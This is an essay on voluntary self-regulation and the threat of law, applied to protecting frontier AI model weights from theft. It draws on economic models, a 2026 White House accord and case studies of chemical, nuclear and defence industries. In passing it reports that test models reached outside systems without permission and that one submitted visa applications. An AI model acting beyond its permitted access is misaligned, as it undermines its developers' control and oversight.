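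Other researchers have studied firms that adopt a system mainly for show. Boiral (2007) studied nine Canadian organisations certified under ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard, and found that much of the activity around it was ceremonial. Employees prepared documents for the auditors, but their daily work changed much less. Parker and Nielsen (2006), in *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?*, found that large Australian firms had mostly implemented competition-law compliance systems only partly and without much enthusiasm. Firms that had faced enforcement action had done more.

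Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities that had promised the environmental agency to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, but less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records, which most needed to improve, were also less likely to follow through. Regular inspection seems to do more to make facilities keep such promises than threatening them when they sign.

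Auditors are also a weak point. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund, and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. The result probably applies to other industries, because any auditor has reason to please a client who can replace them.

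### The frameworks developers write for themselves

Frontier developers already take the first steps of meta-regulation without a regulator. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own frameworks. In a typical framework, the company names capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon. It tests new models for them and commits to stronger safeguards once a model crosses a threshold.

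These safeguards include protection against theft. In 2025, Google DeepMind matched some of its capability thresholds to RAND's security levels. Anthropic's standard for its more dangerous models required defences that would stop most criminal groups, but not the most capable states. These commitments are closer to what frontier AI security needs than most of what governments have asked of the companies.

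A company that writes its own security framework can also change it. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, about a week before releasing the first model under that standard. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Competition partly justifies these changes. A developer that spends heavily on security while its rivals do not may fall behind, and the public gains little if thieves can take an equivalent model from another company. This is a good argument for a common standard, but it also means that a company can loosen its framework just as it becomes expensive to follow.

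In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic called its own security not good enough, which suggests that self-analysis can be candid. Under a voluntary framework, though, the company that finds the shortfall also decides how quickly to fix it. Some American states, starting with California in 2025, have required large developers to publish such frameworks.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. (Later White House statements list xAI as SpaceX.) Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the government, did not sign. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that models under test had reached outside systems without permission. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign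 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks to do with hacking, biology and chemical weapons. It also makes sure that its models do not break into other systems.
2. **An internal team.** The team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
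3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An outsider assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the teams, receive reports from the internal and external auditors, and see that the company fixes what they find.

Banks organise their risk management in much the same way, and the layers match the steps of meta-regulation quite closely. But the accord has no government body that can reject the result, and it creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the accord as making industry self-regulation Washington's formal response to a run of safety failures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,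 signed it but called it only "a start".

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when officials met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what they agreed:

| By | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and announce a dated plan for building technical controls |
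| 31 January 2027 | Settle the minimum standards that the controls must meet, and try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord |

Dates are an improvement, since outsiders can now see whether a company has hired an auditor on time. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and companies face no penalty for missing theirs. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls should cover. The auditors are also due to start before the companies have finished writing the minimum standards, so at first they will have little to audit against. Each company also hires its own auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

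The companies also have to decide what counts as a good result, and the science is unsettled. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed governance framework, notes that experts have no agreed way to evaluate loss of control over a model, or even its ability to help with cyberattacks. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expects companies left to themselves to measure a narrow set of things. The list covers whether AI can develop itself, how capable it is in fields such as hacking and biology, and how well people can control it, but not how well the companies protect model weights from theft.

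### Thieves or misbehaving models?

The accord mostly concerns how models behave. In Mascellino's account, none of the four commitments deals with outsiders stealing model weights. "Cybersecurity" appears among the risks to monitor, but as something a capable model might threaten. The December milestones have the same focus. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the planned controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

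Controls that stop a model from breaking out of a test environment would also help to prevent theft of its weights, since an escaped model could in principle copy them to an outside computer. Nguyen describes the accord as strengthening "internal security controls", a phrase broad enough to include protection against theft. Faisal reports that the companies must also produce a roadmap on cybersecurity risks by the end of December, which could cover their own defences if they chose to include them. But an auditor could still approve every control in the accord at a company where a foreign intelligence service was already inside the network.

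The voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the Biden administration in July 2023 went further on security. Four of those companies also signed the 2026 accord. *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, lists "investments in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" among the commitments. These safeguards were meant to protect unreleased model weights. The 2023 commitments had no audit layer or deadlines, so a company could satisfy them by spending some money. An agreement that applied the 2026 procedure to the safeguards covered in 2023 would come closer to meta-regulation of security than either does alone.

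The developers' own frameworks also address more of this subject than the accord does. They name thresholds, attach security requirements to them and, in Google DeepMind's case, use a scale that outsiders can look up. The accord's advantage is that it provides for an external auditor. Its signatories could combine the two by having the auditor assess each company against its published framework, including the parts on theft. The December milestones don't require this.

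### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump announced on 4 October 2026, follows up the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, and Scott Kupor. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that it has no statutory authority. Its members can use their own agencies' powers, but the force itself cannot fine a developer or make it hand over its security plan.

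The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle the technology. That period ends in mid-February 2027, soon after the last of the accord's deadlines. The members asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure;
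- biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses;
- "model control and accountability".

Participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to the White House account reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Faisal reports that the companies will deal with the force through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association.

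Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards) and other problems. Of the new arrangements, this system is the most likely to deal with theft, because a break-in at a developer would presumably count as a breach. It would also give officials the information about failures that Parker thinks regulators need to improve their own rules. However, the force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, not a theft, as Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The force's leaders then told AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate correction, but did not explain what would happen to a company that was late.

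A reporting system also needs a definition of what to report. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure in 2022 and, four years later, still had no settled definition of an incident that companies must report. Firms also hesitate to report attacks because a report can become evidence against them. On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage infrastructure providers to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). The law that covers sharing cyber threat information was due to expire the following month, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*. If Congress lets it lapse, companies will have another reason not to report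 attacks while the task force is asking them to do so.

The government's most experienced testers work at the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had asked some CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Meta-regulation depends far more on the overseer's judgement than a fixed rule does, so a developer needs to believe that its standing with the president will not affect the assessment of its plan.

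Some proposals would strengthen this arrangement. Nguyen expects the six companies to form a self-regulatory organisation like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers, and wants public interest groups and national security laboratories to have a say in its standards. FINRA is a demanding model, since it can fine and expel its members and answers to a federal regulator. Ball would instead reward developers for opting in. Government would license private bodies to certify them, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Several such bodies would compete, with measures to keep them from competing by lowering standards. Ball's list of safeguards does not include protecting model weights from theft, but the list is not exhaustive and a certifier could add it.

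## Why would voluntary cooperation need the threat of law behind it?

A company that signs a voluntary accord accepts burdens that the law does not impose. A common explanation is that the company expects refusal to lead to a law that would be worse for it. Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, developed this idea in the 1990s, partly with his colleague Renate Mayntz. Scholars call it the shadow of hierarchy, where hierarchy means the state's power to impose decisions on people who oppose them. If the idea is right, the White House accord and the testing agreements will last only while the companies think that Washington might otherwise compel them.

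### Bargaining while the state keeps its power in reserve

*Governance with/out Government* (Börzel, 2010) retraces Scharpf's argument that companies facing the cost of a rule can use negotiations to weaken or block it. The state can settle such a conflict by deciding who pays, so Scharpf considered hierarchy the better method in principle. But the state seldom meets all the conditions for doing this well, and the companies often know more about the problem. If the two sides negotiate while the state keeps in reserve the power to impose a rule, the companies contribute their knowledge and can no longer count on avoiding a rule by refusing a deal.

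The threat has to be believable. Börzel (2012), in *How Much Statehood Does It Take*, says the shadow of hierarchy exists when the state credibly threatens to adopt and enforce binding rules if others don't act. Héritier and Lehmkuhl, in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, a 2008 introduction to a set of European studies, say a firm considers how likely lawmakers are to act and what they would do. They expect a divided government to be less convincing, as when two departments of the European Commission disagreed about whether to legislate. They also expect officials to have less control over an industry whose technology is complex, which is a problem for AI security.

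Wolf, Collin and Coni-Zimmer (2017), in *Legitimization of Private and Public Regulation*, argue that some shadow of hierarchy is always present, because a state can at least in theory step in. That is probably true of any country with a working legislature, but it makes the theory hard to test, because there would be no voluntary scheme without a threat to use for comparison. It is more useful to ask whether cooperation grows and shrinks with the strength of the threat.

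### Starting to cooperate and continuing

Companies could need the threat of law to start cooperating but not to continue, or the reverse, though people often treat these as one claim. A developer might sign a voluntary agreement only because it feared a law, then buy the equipment, train its staff and carry on out of habit. Another might sign gladly with no law in prospect, then gradually stop cooperating when the work became expensive.

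Börzel argues that it may take a threat to bring companies to an agreement, because they have no duty to provide public goods and negotiating takes time and money. Once they have agreed, the threat makes it less tempting to go back on the deal. An industry association can rarely hold its members to an agreement by itself, because it seldom has sanctions harsh enough to stop them cheating. Xepapadeas (2004) distinguishes joining a scheme from complying with it, and suggests that a successful scheme may need some mandatory features to secure compliance. The timing of the threat matters too. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, found that European companies took up self-regulation under the threat of legislation, but then carried it out under a much weaker threat.

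Signing a voluntary commitment shows only that a company was willing to make it at the time. In 2023, seven AI companies promised the Biden administration that they would invest in protecting unreleased model weights. To learn whether they kept investing because of the promise, one would have to know what they spent in later years and what they would have spent without it.

### What a threat is worth in dollars

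The economists Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled the bargain between a regulator and a polluter. The polluter compares the cost of an agreement with the cost of a law that may or may not pass. A simplified version needs only three quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the government will impose a mandate if the company refuses to cooperate.
- *M* is what the mandate would cost the company, after subtracting any benefit it got from obeying.
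- *b* is the private benefit of the voluntary measures, such as fewer thefts or more trusting customers.

The most that a developer will spend voluntarily is *p* × *M* + *b*, where *p* is the chance that a mandate passes if the developer refuses to cooperate, *M* is what the mandate would cost it, and *b* is its private benefit from cooperating. Suppose that a security mandate would cost a developer $100 million and has a 0.4 chance of passing unless it cooperates. Refusing then costs the developer $40 million on average, so it should accept any voluntary burden up to that amount. If the chance falls to 0.1, the limit falls to $10 million. A private benefit of $15 million would raise these limits to $55 million and $25 million.

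| Chance of a mandate | Limit from the threat alone | Limit with a $15 million private benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $40 million | $55 million |
| 0.1 | $10 million | $25 million |

When the threat of law falls by three quarters, a developer's effort also falls by three quarters if it gets no private benefit from the work, and by a little over half if it does. The private benefit sustains a minimum level of effort, but the developer had reason to do that much without any agreement, so the government can't take credit for it.

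These figures are limits, and the actual deal may be smaller. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), the working paper that preceded their article, Segerson and Miceli showed that a single firm and a regulator can always find an agreement that suits both. One reason is flexibility. If choosing its own methods lets a developer do $100 million worth of work for $80 million, then $40 million of voluntary spending buys work that would cost $50 million under a mandate. The government can expect only $40 million worth on average if it waits for Congress, so both sides gain from any deal between $40 million and $50 million worth of work. Where the deal falls in that range depends on who bargains better. Segerson and Miceli also found that if legislation is likely enough, an agreement can reach the level of effort that is best for society, though it may not.

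*M* is also smaller if the law would be hard to enforce. As Heyes (1998) explains, the standard economic view is that a firm obeys an existing rule only if obeying costs no more than the penalty times the chance of being caught. Suppose the security mandate carries a $200 million fine and inspectors would catch one offender in five. Ignoring the law would cost the developer $40 million on average, which is cheaper than spending $100 million to obey it. A 0.4 chance of such a law therefore supports only $16 million of voluntary effort. The reduction in *M* could be large for weight theft, which may leave no trace.

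### Why effort may sag after signing

Signing is worth less to a developer if the government might legislate anyway. If signing only reduces the chance of a mandate from 0.4 to 0.3, rather than removing it, the developer gains $10 million instead of $40 million. Delmas and Terlaak (2002), in *Regulatory Commitment to Negotiated Agreements*, compared American, German, Dutch and French pollution agreements and made the same point: firms are unlikely to act if they think that later rule changes could destroy the benefits of their effort. A government that wants a generous deal therefore has to make a convincing promise not to legislate.

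But the more convincing the promise, the less the company has to fear afterwards. Lawmakers move on, and a bill's supporters lose their best argument once the industry can point to an accord. Reviving the bill takes time. Glachant (2004) models this problem in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*. Since hardly any voluntary agreements are legally binding, a regulator can punish a polluter that breaks one only by going back to Congress. The polluter compares the cost of keeping its promise now with the discounted cost of a future law. Some polluters will sign with no intention of complying, just to postpone the law.

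The developer with the $15 million private benefit has promised $40 million of security work. Suppose that, once it has signed, it sees a 0.2 chance that the government would notice a broken promise and revive the mandate. The mandate would arrive a year later, and the developer values a dollar a year from now at 80 cents today. The threat is now worth 0.2 × 0.8 × $100 million, or $16 million. Adding the private benefit gives $31 million, which is less than the $40 million cost of the promise, so the developer will break it. It then has no reason to spend even $31 million, and will do only the work that pays for itself, plus whatever it needs to appear to comply.

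A smaller promise, costing $30 million, would have held, as would the original one if the chance of a revived mandate had stayed above about 0.31. Glachant similarly concludes that a regulator may have to ask for less to get compliance, and that a non-binding agreement never quite achieves the best result for society.

An imperfect agreement can be better than the law Congress would pass. In Glachant's model, the polluter weakens the law by lobbying Congress, and an agreement saves the polluter the cost of lobbying. If lawmakers resist lobbying and the polluter is patient, the agreement does better than legislation, because the threatened law is strict and the polluter cares about it. But if lawmakers are easily swayed, agreements do better with impatient polluters.

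How much effort declines also depends on the kind of work. Hardware that limits how fast data can leave a building stays in place after managers lose interest, and removing it would cost money. But much of weight security is work that staff must repeat, such as reviewing who has access, testing defences and extending protection to each new model. A developer can gradually do less of this work without openly breaking any promise.

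### When the threat covers a whole industry

Legislation usually applies to every company in an industry, which gives each one a reason to let the others do the work. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, illustrate this with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The regulator wants to cut the total from 20 units to 16, and will tax emissions at $4 a unit if the firms don't manage it voluntarily. If both take part, each cuts 2 units. If only one does, it has to cut all 4. Their profits are:

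| | Firm B takes part | Firm B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A takes part** | $96 each | A earns $84, B earns $100 |
| **Firm A refuses** | A earns $100, B earns $84 | $64 each |

If firm B refuses, firm A earns more by taking part ($84) than by refusing and paying the tax, but if firm B takes part, firm A earns more by refusing. So one firm does all the work while the other profits from it. Together they still meet the target, though at a higher total cost than if they had shared the work. If the regulator instead wants a total of 12 units, a firm that does all the work earns no more than it would under the tax, so both may refuse.

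Dawson and Segerson conclude that free-riding need not ruin a voluntary scheme. It is a bigger problem for weight security, because one developer's extra guards do nothing for a rival's weights, whereas one firm's extra pollution cuts make up for another's failure. If two developers have similar models, a thief will target the less protected one. An industry-wide threat of law would have to be strong enough to bring in every developer with a dangerous model, or the government would need a way to threaten the laggard alone.

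A joint agreement may also contain only weak commitments. Glachant describes a model by Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti in which several firms negotiate together and the firm most opposed to regulation largely determines the terms.

### The paradox of weak governments

If companies cooperate because they fear the state, they should cooperate more with a strong state than with a weak one. But a government has little reason to share decisions with companies if it can easily impose a rule, and strong reason to if it lacks money or expertise. Börzel infers that cooperation works best under a "medium shadow", where the state is strong enough to threaten companies but still needs their help.

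*Governance without a state* (Börzel and Risse, 2010) discusses the resulting paradox in countries whose institutions are too weak to adopt and enforce binding rules. Their governments most need companies to provide what the state can't, but have the least power to make them do it. These governments may also avoid partnerships for fear of capture by companies with better lawyers and engineers. If a company fails at a task that a weak government has handed over, the government can't take the task back.

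The United States is not a weak state in this sense. It can collect taxes, send inspectors and enforce court orders against any developer in its territory. But a strong state can be weak on a particular subject, and few officials could write a good rule for stopping an attack that another state has made a top priority. Börzel also notes that unstable majorities and frequent changes of government make companies doubt that a state will enforce an agreement. So the US government may be able to make a believable threat about basic security but struggle to make one about SL4 and SL5, where it most needs the developers' cooperation.

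Blackman, Lyon and Sisto (2006), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements When Regulatory Capacity Is Weak*, suggest how a voluntary agreement could help even when the threat of regulation is weak. They set out to explain agreements in developing countries, many of which the signatories ignored. In their model, the regulator promises not to punish anyone during a grace period, then imposes stiffer penalties than it could without the agreement. They assume that stiffer penalties become politically possible because the firms have broken a well-publicised promise. Firms invest less at first and more later. They found that the agreement could leave society better off if effective regulation was otherwise unlikely and the agreement allowed a large enough increase in penalties.

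A government could use such a period to hire and train people who can judge a developer's defences. The model does not help if a serious theft happens before the period ends, and it works only if developers believe that the penalties will come.

### What else might keep developers honest

Börzel and Risse think researchers have overlooked "functional equivalents" to the shadow of hierarchy, meaning other pressures that can have the same effect. Börzel's 2010 paper describes several, and some apply to frontier developers.

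The simplest explanation for cooperation without a legal threat is that companies provide a good because they need it and nobody else will supply it. Multinational companies in South Africa invested heavily in fighting HIV and AIDS because the disease threatened their business. Developers likewise protect model weights because they own them, and would do so without government pressure. This is the strongest objection to applying the shadow of hierarchy to frontier AI security. Developers have more reason to act on their own than polluters, who gain little from cleaner air, because a developer that loses its weights may lose its lead over competitors.

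The South African companies also show the limits of this motive. They tended to restrict prevention and treatment to employees and their families until outside pressure pushed them to go further. A developer will similarly protect what it stands to lose, so ownership would justify only $20 million of the $50 million cost of the isolated network in the earlier example. Justifying the other $30 million would take a 0.3 chance of a $100 million mandate, or equivalent pressure. Ownership may also become a weaker motive as a model ages. Once a better model is on sale, the old weights are worth less to the developer, but they could still be dangerous if stolen.

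Customers are another source of pressure. *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation* (Cavaliere, 1999) models a firm whose customers can't easily judge the quality of its products. The firm has a reason to cut corners if it sells to them only once, but it may keep quality up to build a reputation if it sells to them repeatedly. Concern for reputation probably protects customers' data better than it protects model weights. A hospital that uses a developer's model suffers if its records leak, but its service continues as before if someone copies the weights. A theft also harms a developer's reputation only if people find out, and the developer may never learn of it or may keep it quiet. Business customers can still raise the general standard of security, since the same passwords and networks often protect both data and weights.

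A scheme can encourage cooperation by offering its members something that outsiders don't get. In AI security, the obvious example is intelligence about attackers, which a government can share only with developers that cooperate. This incentive should hold up better than the threat of law when lawmakers' interest in regulating changes, because developers need new intelligence every month. But withholding warnings from a careless developer would make its weights even easier to steal, so the government might be reluctant to do it.

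An insurer that has to pay for a theft also has reason to inspect the developer's defences and charge more if they are weak. But its premiums would reflect only the losses it covers, which are the developer's own and whatever the developer owes to others. If the law does not make developers compensate strangers for harm done with stolen weights, premiums will not reflect that harm. Legislatures and courts decide who is liable, so the pressure insurers put on developers also depends on the state. Börzel's 2012 paper makes the same argument about alternatives to the threat of law in general. It argues that markets need some regulation to work, and that campaigns against a company are most effective when a state or international body takes up the complaint. That state need not be the company's own, since a foreign government can set conditions for selling in its market.

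The last objection is that threats can weaken goodwill. Ayres and Braithwaite feared this, and Short and Toffel's study of American facilities suggests it can happen. Börzel also thinks that lasting compliance requires people to accept the norm, which depends more on persuasion than on incentives.

The formula can account for this. Suppose the $15 million private benefit consists of pride and a sense of duty, and an explicit threat would destroy both. Raising the chance of a mandate from 0.1 to 0.2 adds $10 million of pressure but loses $15 million of goodwill, so the limit falls from $25 million to $20 million. Raising the chance to 0.4 brings the limit to $40 million even with no goodwill left. A small increase in the threat may therefore lower the limit even when a larger one would raise it.

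How much this matters for weight theft depends on the motives involved. A threat of legislation does not make the weights less valuable to the developer, so it should not weaken the developer's commercial reasons for guarding them. Goodwill matters more when an engineer points out a badly configured server, or when a company reports a break-in that nobody else would have discovered. The law can require such reports, but officials will struggle to punish a company for not reporting a break-in they do not know about.

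## What happened to voluntary schemes when the threat was strong, weak or withdrawn?

The expected-cost model predicts that firms' effort will rise and fall with the threat of law. This is hard to test because governments rarely change the threat without changing other things too. Most researchers have used case studies or compared firms that joined a voluntary scheme with similar firms that did not. Their evidence comes from industries including plastics and nuclear power, and AI companies have built up their own record since 2023.

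### Two threats from Brussels

The best support for the shadow of hierarchy comes from two European recycling agreements. Héritier and Eckert studied how the paper and plastics industries came to regulate themselves around 2000. Paper makers and recyclers promised that by 2005 Europe would recycle 56 percent of the paper it used. Makers of PVC, a plastic used in pipes and window frames, promised to stop using some toxic additives and to recycle 200,000 tonnes of waste a year by 2010. Both industries had reason to expect legislation if they did nothing. The European Commission was preparing a policy paper on PVC, and campaigners wanted a ban.

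The threat weakened once the agreements were in place, but the companies carried on. The PVC makers later reported that they had recycled about 260,000 tonnes in 2010. Several things may have kept the companies going. Anyone could check their progress against numerical targets, the PVC makers reported each year to a committee that included Commission officials and members of the European Parliament, and used paper is worth money. Two agreements can't show which of these mattered, or that a government can usually threaten an industry into an agreement and then turn its attention elsewhere. Few of these conditions apply to weight security, where a developer can't publish a running total of the thefts it has prevented.

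A few years later, the Commission tried a similar threat on freight companies and wrecked the agreement it wanted to help. Meyer (2012), in *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, reconstructed the episode from documents and interviews. The standard international shipping container wastes space when it carries European warehouse pallets, so road, rail and barge companies had developed their own containers, many of which did not suit the others' vehicles. In the 1990s, a group of firms that move freight between road and rail began writing a common standard through CEN, the European standards body. By May 1997 they had agreed on the outline of a container that cranes could lift and stack, with room for 33 pallets instead of 25.

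In 2003 the Commission proposed recognising the design as an official European standard. Companies could still use other containers, but officials hinted at further laws to favour the standard one and refused to give details. Rumours spread of tax breaks and of a deadline for taking other containers off the market. The firms believed the threat because the department responsible had a reputation for imposing rules on them.

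Companies that had ignored the committee now had a reason to care what it decided. Road hauliers, barge operators and shipping lines joined the process or lobbied politicians, which cost less than sending engineers to meetings. The barge operators complained that the wider containers would cut their loads by a quarter. The consensus inside CEN collapsed, and CEN never held a vote. The EU's member governments dropped the proposal after one round of discussion. The European Parliament voted to make the container narrower, which would have stopped it from carrying the pallets. The Commission withdrew the proposal in March 2008.

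Meyer concludes that some firms would welcome regulation that hurts their competitors more than it hurts them. Meyer also concludes that self-regulation often works because a small, like-minded group does it quietly. A threat of law brings in companies with other interests, and the legislative process gives them several points at which they can block an agreement.

This is a single case, and the scheme may already have been in trouble, because the industry had still not adopted the standard six years after the agreement. The threat was also unusual, because officials hinted that they would favour a design that suited some firms better than others, instead of threatening a law that all of them would dislike. Something similar could happen in AI if a government threatened to make one group's security practices compulsory. A rule on how chips must protect model weights could suit Google, which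 designs its own chips, better than developers that rent their computing, and each side would lobby for its own version. A government that wants cooperation may do better to threaten to require a result, such as stopping a given kind of attacker, and let firms choose the method.

### Chemical companies and their codes

A threat can also come from public opinion. After gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, Americans lost confidence in the whole chemical industry. By 1990 only 14 percent had a favourable opinion of it, down from 30 percent ten years earlier. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish between companies. The industry's trade association responded in October 1989 with the Responsible Care programme, which it required every member to adopt.

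The programme had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but did not say how far a company should cut its pollution. Each company graded its own progress, no outsider had to check the grade, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether this was enough. The study followed 3,606 American chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic-release figures that the law required them to report. It gave more weight to the more dangerous chemicals and compared each facility with others of its size and line of business. Companies in the programme owned about a third of the facilities.

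The programme made no visible difference to how fast its members improved. Simple comparisons suggested that members improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. Companies that polluted more than others of their kind were more likely to be members, which fits the suspicion that some joined to deflect criticism. Over the same years, the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members kept to their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn campaigners' and investors' attention to the companies outside it.

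The study's figures on releases do not capture accidents, transport or workers' safety, which Responsible Care also covered. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. Still, this is one of the few cases in which researchers could compare members of a voluntary scheme with outsiders over a decade, and they could do so only because the law forced both groups to publish their releases. King and Lenox point out that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries, and AI security is clearly one of them.

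The industry itself moved towards outside checks. By 1998, some of its leaders had publicly called the results disappointing. When newspapers covered the research again in 2002, an industry representative replied that the association had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme, with third parties verifying the results (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

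Short and Toffel's study of 1993 to 2003 records on facilities covered by the Clean Air Act helps to explain what Responsible Care lacked. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators watched them closely, and less likely when regulators explicitly threatened them. This may be because a manager who expects an inspection has a reason to keep a promise, whereas a threat only gives the manager a reason to make one. These findings are correlations, and regulators probably threaten the facilities they already distrust, though Short and Toffel found the pattern separately from the tendency of facilities with bad records to break their promises. They conclude that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

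### Reactors, defence contractors and pipelines

Theft of model weights has more in common with rare disasters and break-ins than with pollution, which happens daily and which a factory can measure. Three American industries have tried to prevent such disasters or break-ins with some mixture of voluntary effort and law.

Electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island reactor accident. Every two years or so, teams that include engineers from other companies inspect each plant for weaknesses and grade it. INPO keeps the reports confidential and tells chief executives in private how their plants compare. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a review by US congressional auditors, found that INPO had no legal authority over the companies. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, has that authority and keeps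 its own inspectors at the plants. The two bodies share some information, but the companies did not set up INPO to replace the regulator.

The arrangement appears to have worked. In the United States, unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of poor operation, fell from about seven a year at a typical reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. It is impossible to say how much of the fall INPO caused, because the regulator also tightened its rules after the accident. Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of INPO, thought it highly successful and called the regulator the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice chose to show the regulator its assessment of a plant, and that the regulator ordered a shutdown in one case. A company that ignored its peers therefore had reason to worry that they would turn to the regulator.

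INPO also had advantages that had nothing to do with the regulator. There were few companies, and most sold electricity in their own territories at prices set by the states, so they could help each other without helping a competitor. They also recognised that one company's actions affected them all, which according to the NRC is why they committed themselves to INPO. Frontier developers are even fewer, and a disastrous theft from one of them might bring strict laws on the rest. But they compete hard, and a Google engineer who spent a week studying OpenAI's defences would learn things that OpenAI would rather keep from Google. A peer review scheme for the security of model weights would probably need reviewers who don't work for a rival. It would also lack the regulatory threat that backed INPO, because no federal regulator can shut down a developer over poor security.

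Defence contractors were bound by a rule, but almost nobody checked whether they followed it. From the end of 2017 the Pentagon required companies holding its sensitive but unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements, and the companies assessed themselves. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general examined a small number of contractors and found that they had not consistently put the required protections in place, including basic ones such as strong passwords.

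One contractor, MORSECORP, shows how inaccurate a company's own assessment could be. In 2021 it reported a security score of 104 out of 110. The next year a consultant it had hired put the score at minus 142, on a scale that runs down to minus 203. The company did not correct its entry for almost a year, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle a case under the law against false claims to the government. One case can't show how common this was, but the company went more than two years without reporting an honest score, despite a legal duty and the risk of a fraud case.

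The Pentagon announced a replacement, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, in 2019. Contractors complained about the cost, officials simplified the scheme in 2021, and the requirements began to appear in contracts in November 2025. The amount of checking depends on what a company holds:

- Companies with the least sensitive information, the majority, still assess themselves.
- About 77,000 companies with more sensitive information will need a certificate from an accredited outside assessor. The rule set November 2026 as the start of this phase.
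- About 1,500 companies that hold information of particular interest to foreign states will also face government assessors.

It is too early to know whether the new scheme has made contractors more secure. Contractors choose and pay their outside assessors, so it may have the same problem that Duflo and colleagues found among pollution auditors in Gujarat. A backstop can also take years to build. In this case, six years passed between the announcement and the first contracts, even though the Pentagon was the customer and could refuse to buy from anyone who objected.

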